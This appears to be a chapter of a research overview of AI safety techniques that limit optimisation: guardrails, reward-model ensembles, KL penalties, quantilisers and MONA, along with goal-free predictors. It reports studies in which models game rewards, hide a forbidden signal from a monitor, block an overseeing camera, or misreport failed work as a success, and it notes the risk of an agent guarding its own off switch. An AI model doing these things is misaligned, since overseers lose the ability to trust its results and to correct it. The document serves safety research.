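In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use similar reasoning to design a guardrail, a separate check that rejects a proposed action if it might be too dangerous. They compare it to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world, so the true chance of harm cannot be higher than the highest estimate any member gives. The guardrail's decision also depends on how plausible each theory is, because some fit the evidence badly.

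In the simplest version, the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the theory with the highest product as its bound. In the invented case, C has the highest product, so the bound is 0.5. When C's weight falls to 0.001, its product falls to 0.0005, below B's, and the bound becomes 0.02. Bengio and colleagues prove that with enough data the true chance of harm is no higher than this bound, but their proof doesn't establish how much data is needed.

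An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its observations are not independent. For this case the guardrail keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all the more probable ones. The bound is the highest chance of harm that any of these theories predicts. It holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

α < δ × starting weight of the true theory

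For example, if the true theory started with a weight of 0.1 and the designers want 99 per cent assurance, α has to be below 0.001. Model C would then stay in the set even at a weight of 0.001, and the guardrail would still reject the action. A stronger guarantee therefore keeps unlikely theories in the set for longer.

The proof requires the agent to give the true theory some weight from the start. Otherwise, the agent will come to favour the theories closest to the truth, which may fit all the observations so far but leave out the danger. In the invented case, suppose the action has a 90 per cent chance of causing harm in a way that none of the three models includes. After C drops out, the agent would estimate the worst plausible risk at 2 per cent and go ahead.

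Someone also has to define harm or supply data about it. Bengio and colleagues warn that two theories of the data, "harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm", fit equally well for as long as the recording works. If the agent tampers with the records, the data will favour the second theory. A cautious guardrail that keeps both theories could block the first act of tampering, provided the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful.

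The guardrail was tested on a toy problem in which an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times. High rewards were desirable, but a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected little and explosions were common. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average of the theories, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The risk limit for each action has to be low, because a 10 per cent risk repeated 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

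For anything larger than a toy problem, a neural network would have to estimate the weights and risks. That network might be part of a "Scientist AI", Bengio's broader proposal for a system that predicts without pursuing goals. Bengio and colleagues say that stopping an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the estimate is an open problem. Someone could also remove the guardrail, since it is a separate component, whereas the pessimism of Cohen and Hutter's agent is part of its planning rule.

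### Reward models that vote

Developers can already estimate uncertainty easily by training several networks for the same job and measuring how much their outputs differ. Researchers have tried this with reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. Optimising heavily for a high score can produce answers that score well but that people don't like, a problem called over-optimisation. If the reward models have different flaws, differences between their scores could reveal such answers.

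For example, suppose five reward models score one answer 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all score another answer 6. The first answer has the higher mean, 7.4 to 6. Taking the lowest score instead puts the second answer ahead, 6 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the mean also puts the second answer ahead, because the first drops to 7.4 − 0.5 × 10.24 = 2.28 while the second stays at 6. Under both rules, disagreement lowers the first answer's reward, so training favours it less.

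Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained five smaller reward models on its preferences. In some runs, they made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. They generated up to 12,500 answers per question and picked the one with the best score. They saw no over-optimisation with the two cautious rules, but they did see it with the plain mean when some labels were wrong. For mid-sized reward models, the ensembles improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30 per cent when the labels were correct and 75 per cent when some were wrong.

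In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced over-optimisation. To eliminate it, Coste and colleagues also had to add a small penalty for KL divergence from the original model. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times larger, which reduced performance.

The ensembles in that experiment shared the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five networks from scratch and trained five reward models from each, making 25 for every task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar examples, but they disagreed much more about answers from a language model that had been trained to score highly on one of them. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed the most, so they made better ensembles. When such an ensemble was used to choose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen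 summary beat the original model's output 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for ensembles with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for single reward models.

Even the more varied ensembles encouraged some unwanted changes in the language model's writing. After training for helpfulness, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with 8 per cent of answers in the human preference data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of summaries and led to more copying from the original text. Training for factual accuracy led to shorter summaries that left out numbers, which left fewer chances for error. All the reward models in each ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

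Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how ensembles extrapolate. Near the border between good and bad answers, the networks can differ and still fit the training data. Optimisation can push answers far from that border, into a region with little training data, where all the networks extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Varshney's warning about the reject option concerned the same weakness in a single classifier.

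### When all the judges share an error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that more careful analysis of the scores cannot solve this problem. Suppose each of J judges makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. Then

variance of the average's error = shared variance + own variance / J

expected disagreement = own variance × (J − 1)/J

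Suppose there are five judges, and their shared and individual errors each have a variance of 1. The error of their average score then has a variance of 1.2, and their disagreement is 0.8. If the shared variance rises to 4, the variance of the average's error rises to 4.2, but the disagreement stays at 0.8. The judges would give the same scores whether long answers were two points better or every judge overrated them by two points. Telling these cases apart requires outside evidence, such as a mathematical check or a person's assessment.

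Adding judges therefore helps less than it appears to. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then J judges are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models acting as judges, which made them worth 9/4.13 = 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, and using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

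Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models on school-level maths problems. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct answers selected by about 3 percentage points and made the scores less inflated. None of the cautious or weighted rules chose significantly better answers than the plain mean. The model that wrote the answers was right in only 3 per cent of its attempts, so the result may not apply to better models.

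*UMM-RM* (2025) merges several specialised sub-networks into one reward model to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) argues that ensembles cannot eliminate over-optimisation without additional information about answers unlike those in the training data, and tries to supply it through a different form of regularisation.

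### Confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations

AI agents have to judge whether they can complete a task before starting it, and they tend to be too optimistic. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), some agents that succeeded on 22 per cent of tasks predicted a 77 per cent success rate. Under the scoring rule with t = 0.75, an agent that gave this estimate for every task would attempt them all and lose an average of 2.12 points per task (0.78 × 3 − 0.22). Asking the agents to look for bugs in their work improved their calibration more than any other method Kaddour and colleagues tried.

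In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) examined both how well models estimate their chances of success and how they act on those estimates. Every model they tested was overconfident. When failure carried a high penalty, the models' decisions about which tasks to accept were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were a poor guide, as temperature was in the steam-line accident. Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although the Claude models did improve. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a long task.

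*Blind Spots* (2026), from October, shows what happens when tasks become harder. The researchers asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks from the description alone, then compared the predictions with the results. The gap between predicted and actual success was:

| Model | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 22 points | 24 points |
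| Qwen3.5-9B | 38 points | 41 points |

All the models lowered their predictions on the harder tasks, so the feedback had the right sign. But their success fell further than their predictions, so the feedback was too weak. The largest model was the least overconfident, which suggests that calibration can improve with capability, at least on tasks of this kind.

Original research is less familiar to AI agents than command-line tasks, and their failures there can be extreme. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve a reinforcement learning method. The agent reported that its "pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. It had not run basic checks, and it blamed poor results on its settings or too little training. Many other runs showed subtler versions of the same behaviour. A rule to stop when uncertain would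 not have stopped this agent, because the agent was not uncertain.

Some of the missing information may exist inside the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often register internally that a problem has no solution, but answer it anyway. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used the internal activity of an agent's network to predict whether the agent would complete its task. On three sets of programming tasks, this worked better than methods that relied on the agent's output. Such a monitor could stop an agent whose stated confidence was too high. But it has to learn from earlier successes and failures, so it could also be wrong about situations unlike any of them.

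## Training objectives that penalise strong optimisation

Acting less when uncertain gives no protection when a system is confidently wrong. Other proposals limit how hard training or search can push for a high score, however certain the system is, because a proxy reward becomes a worse guide the harder a system optimises for it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

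### Why high scores mislead

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as its true quality plus a random error, and quality and error vary equally. An answer that scores 4 points above average then owes about 2 points to quality and 2 to luck. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for independent, normally distributed quality and error with an average error of zero:

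expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Here the proxy score overstates quality, but quality still rises with the score. A fall in quality must have another cause, and Gao and colleagues point to the kind of faulty extrapolation that also causes errors in ensembles. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores even where extra length no longer helps.

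### How true reward rises and then falls

To avoid paying for huge numbers of human judgements, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold model's scores. Coste and colleagues later also used a gold model in place of people to test ensembles of reward models.

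One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. This moves the output away from the base policy, the model's behaviour before optimisation, by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. The unit is the nat, which belongs to natural logarithms. Picking the best of 1,000 answers comes to about 5.9 nats. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

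true reward = d(a − bd)

where a sets how fast quality improves at first and b how fast the proxy's errors overtake it. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. It is back to 1.6 at d = 8, and at d = 10 the whole gain is gone. Any further optimisation leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

These values of a and b only illustrate the shape, since reaching d = 5 would require choosing among about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit data with n up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

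For reinforcement learning the curve was d(a − b log d), which falls more gently, so the gain disappears at 2.7 times the distance of the peak rather than twice. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Methods that learn directly from preferences, with no separate reward model, have the same problem, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to them.

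More preference data delays the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. Their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and learned from a gold model with 70 billion. The researchers raised M from 600 to 300,000, and in the simplest form of the law this 500-fold increase lifts the achievable gain by only about 40 per cent. The law also suggests how to set the limit. K should grow in step with log M, because a lower limit wastes data and a higher one risks over-optimisation.

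The most relevant question for self-limitation is how over-optimisation changes as the language model becomes more capable. Gao and colleagues compared models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less because it started with a better score, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly identical. Over that narrow range, greater capability had little effect on over-optimisation. They warn that their curves may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

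### Reward hacking and capability

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt that did find that capability affects it. Pan and colleagues varied the size of their agents, their training time, and the precision of their actions and observations. The more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some environments, behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold, as it did in BORAX-I's final test, and the true reward dropped sharply.

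*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026) found a threshold in language models too. In its coding environment, hacking appeared only above a certain scale, and only in models where direct probing also revealed a representation of how the evaluator worked. This representation was stronger in instruction-tuned models than in base models of the same family (0.82 against 0.65 for Llama 3), although the instruction-tuned models' safety behaviour partly kept them from acting on it.

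Other recent results suggest the opposite. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents one set of tests, holds back another, and measures hacking as the difference between the two scores. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap shrank as general capability rose, but did not reach zero even for the strongest models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never exploited a flaw in the scoring, while GPT-4o did so in 0.9 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to change a task's constraints, especially in harder versions.

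GPT-4o is older than DeepSeek-R1-Zero and hacked far less, so capability alone does not explain these rates. Training matters a great deal. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with exploitable scoring. Both learned to exploit the scoring and did the same on new tasks with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Neither model behaved badly on tests of character or when there was no reward to guess at.

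The evidence therefore does not show that greater capability consistently raises or lowers the rate of cheating. Better models can more easily do the task properly, which removes one reason to cheat, but they can also find cheats that weaker models would miss. A successful cheat by a stronger model can also do more damage, so expected harm may not fall even if the rate of cheating does.

### What a KL penalty does

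The commonest restraint on optimisation is a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Training then maximises

average proxy reward − β × KL divergence from the base policy

where the designer chooses β. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this to updating a belief. The base policy is the prior, and the reward acts as evidence about which answers to favour.

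In an invented case, a model can give an ordinary answer, a good answer, or one that exploits a flaw in the reward model:

| Answer | Reward | Base probability | With β = 1 | With β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 90% | 76.8% | 5.9% |
| Good | 2 | 10% | 23.2% | 35.8% |
| Exploit | 5 | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 58.3% |

The stronger penalty moves the model towards good answers and keeps the exploit rare. Under the weaker penalty, the model mostly uses the exploit. If the exploit's reward were 20 instead of 5, the model would use it with a probability above 99 per cent even under the stronger penalty.

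The penalty opposes movement away from familiar behaviour, as safety feedback should. But it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability, while the reward for an exploit may have no limit. Making a one-in-a-million answer certain incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, however harmful the answer is.

Gao and colleagues saw little benefit from the penalty in their experiments. With it, training stopped closer to the base policy, but the true score at any given distance was no better than without it. They caution that this result could depend on their training settings.

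### When errors have heavy tails

A KL penalty can fail much more completely if extreme errors in the reward are not rare enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as true value plus error and studies how quickly errors become rarer as their size increases. The error has a "heavy tail" if the probability of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that size increases.

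Suppose that under the base policy the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves as before 99 per cent of the time, and in the remaining 1 per cent chooses answers with errors above 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, at a KL divergence of only

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99) = about 0.15 nats

If the policy instead does this once in 100,000 answers, with errors above a million, the reward still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. The penalty nearly vanishes even though the exploit is more extreme. True value barely changes because almost every answer is the same as before. With a light tail, where the chance of an error above t is e^(−t), raising the reward this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats in both cases.

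Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist whenever the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the base policy. They also prove that relaxing the penalty can raise true value as far as one likes if error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies by using two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for text with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting, since using the best example 1 per cent of the time would require more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is reassuring about those two reward models, but it doesn't explain Gao and colleagues' falling curves. Kwa and colleagues think error and value were probably not independent there,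 so that answers with high errors were also worse.

Capping the score rules out infinite rewards but can introduce other errors. A trading program with capped rewards, for instance, would receive the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

### Why staying close to an imitator may not be enough

The base policy only imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* showed that an agent can stay close to the imitation and still do harm after an unprecedented event. Suppose a trusted human would never take a particular action, but the imitator, trained on limited data, gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. An agent that always takes that action diverges from the imitator by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Its divergence from the human would be infinite, because the human gives the action zero probability.

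More training data helps little. The paper's theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen. It applies whenever the event and the reward are both simple to describe. New events that are simple to describe keep occurring, so the safe KL limit grows extremely slowly with the amount of data.

The researchers tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. One copy played a student, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning played the teacher. The agent was rewarded according to how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers first used an ordinary KL penalty, but once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. They therefore capped the KL divergence at 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

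With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral, 0.5 out of 1. Nearly all the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher was silent only part of the time. A judging model preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent of comparisons, and to the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent.

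A limit of 10 nats lets a behaviour go from 1 chance in 22,000 to certainty. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. The imitator had given this simple, inhuman pattern too high a probability, which made it easy to reach within the limit. Silent teachers are harmless, and the experiment did not test whether a dangerous plan would be as easy to reach.

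The paper's remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which compares several plausible models of the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. If one of the models is correct, an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the human. The restraint would tighten in unfamiliar situations, where the models' predictions differ, but nobody yet knows how to compute it for a real language model.

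### Quantilisers

A quantiliser limits how much more likely any action can become than it was under a base policy. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The system ranks the base policy's actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one at random in proportion to its base probability. If the base policy is modelled on a person and q = 0.01, the system picks from the top 1 per cent of what that person might do, instead of always choosing the highest-scoring action.

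The safety bound takes three steps. An action a with base probability p(a) has a probability of at most p(a)/q after the selection, because the system has discarded everything outside the top fraction and scaled up the rest by 1/q. If the hidden cost of each action, C(a), is never negative, then

expected cost = sum of (new probability × C(a)) ≤ sum of (p(a)/q × C(a)) = c/q

where c is the base policy's expected cost. Suppose a catastrophe counts as a cost of 1, and the base policy causes one in a million decisions, so c = 0.000001. With q = 0.01 the expected cost is at most

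0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or one catastrophe in 10,000 decisions. The bound holds even if the score is completely wrong about which actions are dangerous.

A KL penalty gives no such guarantee for individual actions. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy made extreme answers ten million times as likely at a divergence of 0.15 nats, whereas a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely. Best-of-n sampling similarly makes no answer more than n times as likely. According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor proved that quantilising achieves the highest score possible under a given limit on how much any action's probability may rise. According to a comment on *Explained simply quantilizers*, quantilising suits cases where designers know a safe policy but know nothing about the costs except that they are never negative.

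The bound depends on how safe the base policy is. If that policy causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 decisions instead of once in a million, the bound at q = 0.01 is 10 per cent. MIRI also notes that quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that the factors multiply over successive choices. At q = 0.01, two choices can make a harmful sequence up to 10,000 times as likely, and three can make it up to a million times as likely. If the base policy's risk for the whole three-choice sequence was one in a million, the bound is then 1, so it guarantees nothing. An agent that takes hundreds of steps would have to quantilise over whole plans, and would need a base policy that could already produce good ones.

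### Goals with a set point

A "homeostatic" goal, named after the way a body regulates its temperature, has a target value instead of a maximum. For example, an agent that heats a greenhouse might receive a reward of −(T − 20)², where T is the temperature in °C. The agent scores 0 at 20 °C, −4 at 22 °C and −100 at 30 °C. It loses more reward the further it overshoots, so it has no reason to produce as much heat as it can.

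The target limits the temperature but not the effort the agent puts into maintaining it. Suppose that on one day in a hundred people leave the door open and the temperature drops to 10 °C. The average loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point a day, and the agent could avoid it by locking the door. After that, it could still gain by guarding the heater, the fuel supply and its own off switch against increasingly unlikely disturbances. It could also warm the thermometer instead of the greenhouse.

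Designers could tell the agent to stop once its score is good enough. MIRI points out that building a second agent to maximise the score can be a very effective way to reach a "good enough" result. Kwa and colleagues modelled a system that accepts any outcome with a score above a threshold. They found that if errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects outcomes that are no better on average than unselected ones, because a very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from high true value. The stopping rule therefore needs a modest target and a measurement that the agent cannot influence.

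### Rewarding one step at a time

Some reward hacks take several steps, and the early steps make sense only because they pay off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take away the later payoff. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus the rewards that follow. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it only with

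immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or another model, judges how useful the action will be in the long run without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but training rewards only steps whose value the overseer can recognise.

In the first of three experiments, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The training reward checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, which made the code easy to write, and it earned a high reward but did badly on hidden tests. With MONA, it earned a lower reward but did much better on them.

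In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. Given two applicants who differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh applicant's. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's accuracy.

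The third experiment varied how far ahead the agent optimised. In a small grid, an agent could push one box into a hole for 1 point, after which a camera ended the game. It could also block the camera with a box and then score twice. Agents that optimised over one step pushed in a single box as intended, while those with long horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with very inaccurate approval, agents with some horizons did well without cheating.

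The method depends on the overseer approving actions without using their outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model make the loan decision and based the approval on the result, the hidden signals came back. MONA also does not prevent cheats that take a single step, such as code that stores the expected test answers. More capable agents can do more in one step, so developers would have to keep shortening the steps. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for today's systems, because the risks are still limited and MONA also rules out good strategies that the overseer does not understand.

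### How the methods meet the five conditions

| Method | Right sign? | Strong enough? | Fast enough? | Holds across states? | Resists override? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | Not if an exploit's reward is very large | Yes, during training | Weakest in new situations | No, β can be zero |
| Quantiliser | Yes | For one decision, if the base policy is safe enough | Yes, before each action | Weakens over long sequences | No, q can be tiny |
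| Set point | Yes, for the measured quantity | Does not limit effort | Depends on the measurement | Fails if the measurement does | No, and the agent may resist changes to its target |
| MONA | Yes, for multi-step hacks | Only if approval ignores outcomes | Yes, during training | Only where the overseer can judge each step | No, longer horizons often perform better |

The strength of Doppler broadening in a reactor depends on the fuel's composition, whereas a designer chooses how strongly these methods limit optimisation and usually has a reason to choose a weaker setting. Gao and colleagues set their KL penalty to zero for most of their experiments because it widened the gap between proxy and true scores. The settings don't tighten automatically as the model improves, so somebody has to notice when a stronger one is needed and accept the loss in performance.

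A training penalty also does not necessarily act in the deployed model. The KL term affects how training changes the parameters, but it is not applied to the model's plans afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step hacks from training but does not guarantee that the finished model will never attempt one. Users can also add optimisation after training, which the penalty does not limit. If a developer holds a model to 10 nats of KL divergence and a customer then uses a flawed scoring program to pick the best of 1,000 answers, that selection can add up to 5.9 nats.

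## Predictors built without goals

Penalties on optimisation limit how hard a system pursues its goal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposes building systems that have no goal and only predict. This would be hazard elimination, because a system with no preference about the future has no reason to deceive people or resist being switched off. It could still make mistakes, and people could use its correct answers to do harm.

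### What makes a system an agent

Bengio calls the design the Scientist AI, and LawZero, a research organisation he founded, is developing it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) traces agency to three properties. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal in this sense because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that only learns to match its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if its designers give one category double weight.

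The 2025 paper argues that an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most escapes. The Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, can only report probabilities, and is meant to have no goals. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's 2026 overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, claims only that removing one property substantially reduces the risk.

### Separating facts from claims

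A language model that has only been pretrained is also just a predictor, but it predicts text, which people write to persuade, sell and entertain. When the model continues their writing, it can reproduce their goals along with their knowledge. It also learns how often people make a claim, which is a poor guide to whether the claim is true.

LawZero's remedy is contextualisation, rewriting the training data so that each claim names its source. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes the true claim "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth". Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are written as plain facts. The truth of any other claim is a latent variable, which the system never observes and has to infer. If the internet filled up with assertions that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would become more likely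 to repeat them, whereas a model trained on contextualised data would mainly learn more about the people making them.

### From training record to answer

Suppose three websites state that a drug lowers blood pressure. Contextualisation turns these statements into three records, each with a source and a date.

In training, a network called the generator proposes statements that could explain the records. It has to include the claim itself, "the drug lowers blood pressure", and might add "all three websites copied one press release". A second network, the estimator, starts with random parameters and learns to give each statement a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the records. Say the claim starts at 20 per cent, and each website would make it with a probability of 80 per cent if it were true and 30 per cent if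 it were false. If the websites judged independently, the posterior is

0.2 × 0.8³ / (0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.3³) = about 83 per cent

If they all copied one press release, the three records are worth only one:

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40 per cent

A user later asks for the probability that the drug lowers blood pressure. The estimator can answer immediately, or it can average over explanations from the generator. If it assigns a 70 per cent probability to the websites being independent, the answer is 0.7 × 83 + 0.3 × 40, or about 70 per cent. The user can also inspect the explanations. The generator doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the estimator evaluates everything the generator produces.

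Before the answer goes out, a guardrail uses the estimator again to compare the chance of serious harm if the system releases the answer with the chance if it doesn't. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, measure the difference in log-odds, where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). If releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the difference is

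log(0.002/0.998) − log(0.001/0.999) = about 0.69

With a limit of 0.5, the system would withhold the answer.

### Keeping consequences out of training

The estimator might still pick up a goal during training. LawZero's main protection against this is consequence invariance, which requires that no training signal depend on the downstream effects of a prediction.

Suppose developers have two versions of a system that forecasts bank failures, and both fit the past equally well. If the developers release both and keep the one whose forecasts come true more often, they may select the one whose alarming forecasts start bank runs, even though nobody wanted such a system. Consequence invariance forbids this kind of selection, so the developers may compare the versions only on data that was fixed beforehand. They can add what happened afterwards to the data for a later version, as ordinary records.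 MONA also keeps outcomes out of training, but it rewards actions that an overseer approves, whereas the estimator is trained only to match the evidence.

The 2026 paper expresses the idea as a symmetry: if someone relabels possible futures without changing the past or any starting probability, training should proceed in the same way. In the paper's example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the chance that it moves right equals the system's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25 and 75 per cent. Every forecast in that range therefore makes itself correct. A system with a goal could bring the point to +10 by forecasting 75 per cent when the point is left of +10 and 25 per cent when it is to the right. A predictor with this symmetry can't do this, because it has to treat +10 and −10 alike. It could still hold the point at 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry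 does not rule out every kind of steering.

Training might also produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among random ones with the same training error, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both values are small but does not measure them. R should be small because the harms in question require many coordinated errors that all make danger look like safety. C should be small because no training signal favours such errors, but the theorem has to assume a limit on C. The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build around the predictor.

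### Why more computation might make it safer

Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power. Each properly posed question has one correct posterior probability, and the training objective reaches its best value only when the system's estimate matches it. More computation brings the estimates closer to that probability. The system can also generate its own practice examples from its theories of the world, so training can continue after real data run out. Bengio and colleagues expect agents to become less safe with more computation, because it helps agents find ways to exploit their reward. If they are right, a Scientist AI's expected harm falls as computation rises, which is the negative coefficient that a safe design needs.

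Several assumptions have to hold for the sign to be negative. The first is that training gets close to the best value, which the theory guarantees only in the limit. The 2026 paper notes that the error rate need not fall steadily. The 2025 paper compares searching for theories to trying to find every mountain in the world when you can barely see and have only an altimeter. If the system never finds a theory that predicts disaster, its estimates can be confidently wrong. Bengio and colleagues would supply every existing scientific theory as a starting point, but that doesn't help with dangers no scientist has thought of.

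The data also have to contain evidence of the danger. More computation brings an estimate closer to what the data support, which may be far from the truth. Suppose an action has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but the data support an estimate of only 1 per cent. If a poorly trained system estimates 10 per cent, better training will move its estimate towards 1 per cent and further from the truth. For such questions the coefficient is positive. The 2026 paper treats the adequacy of the data as a separate question, which its theorems do not settle.

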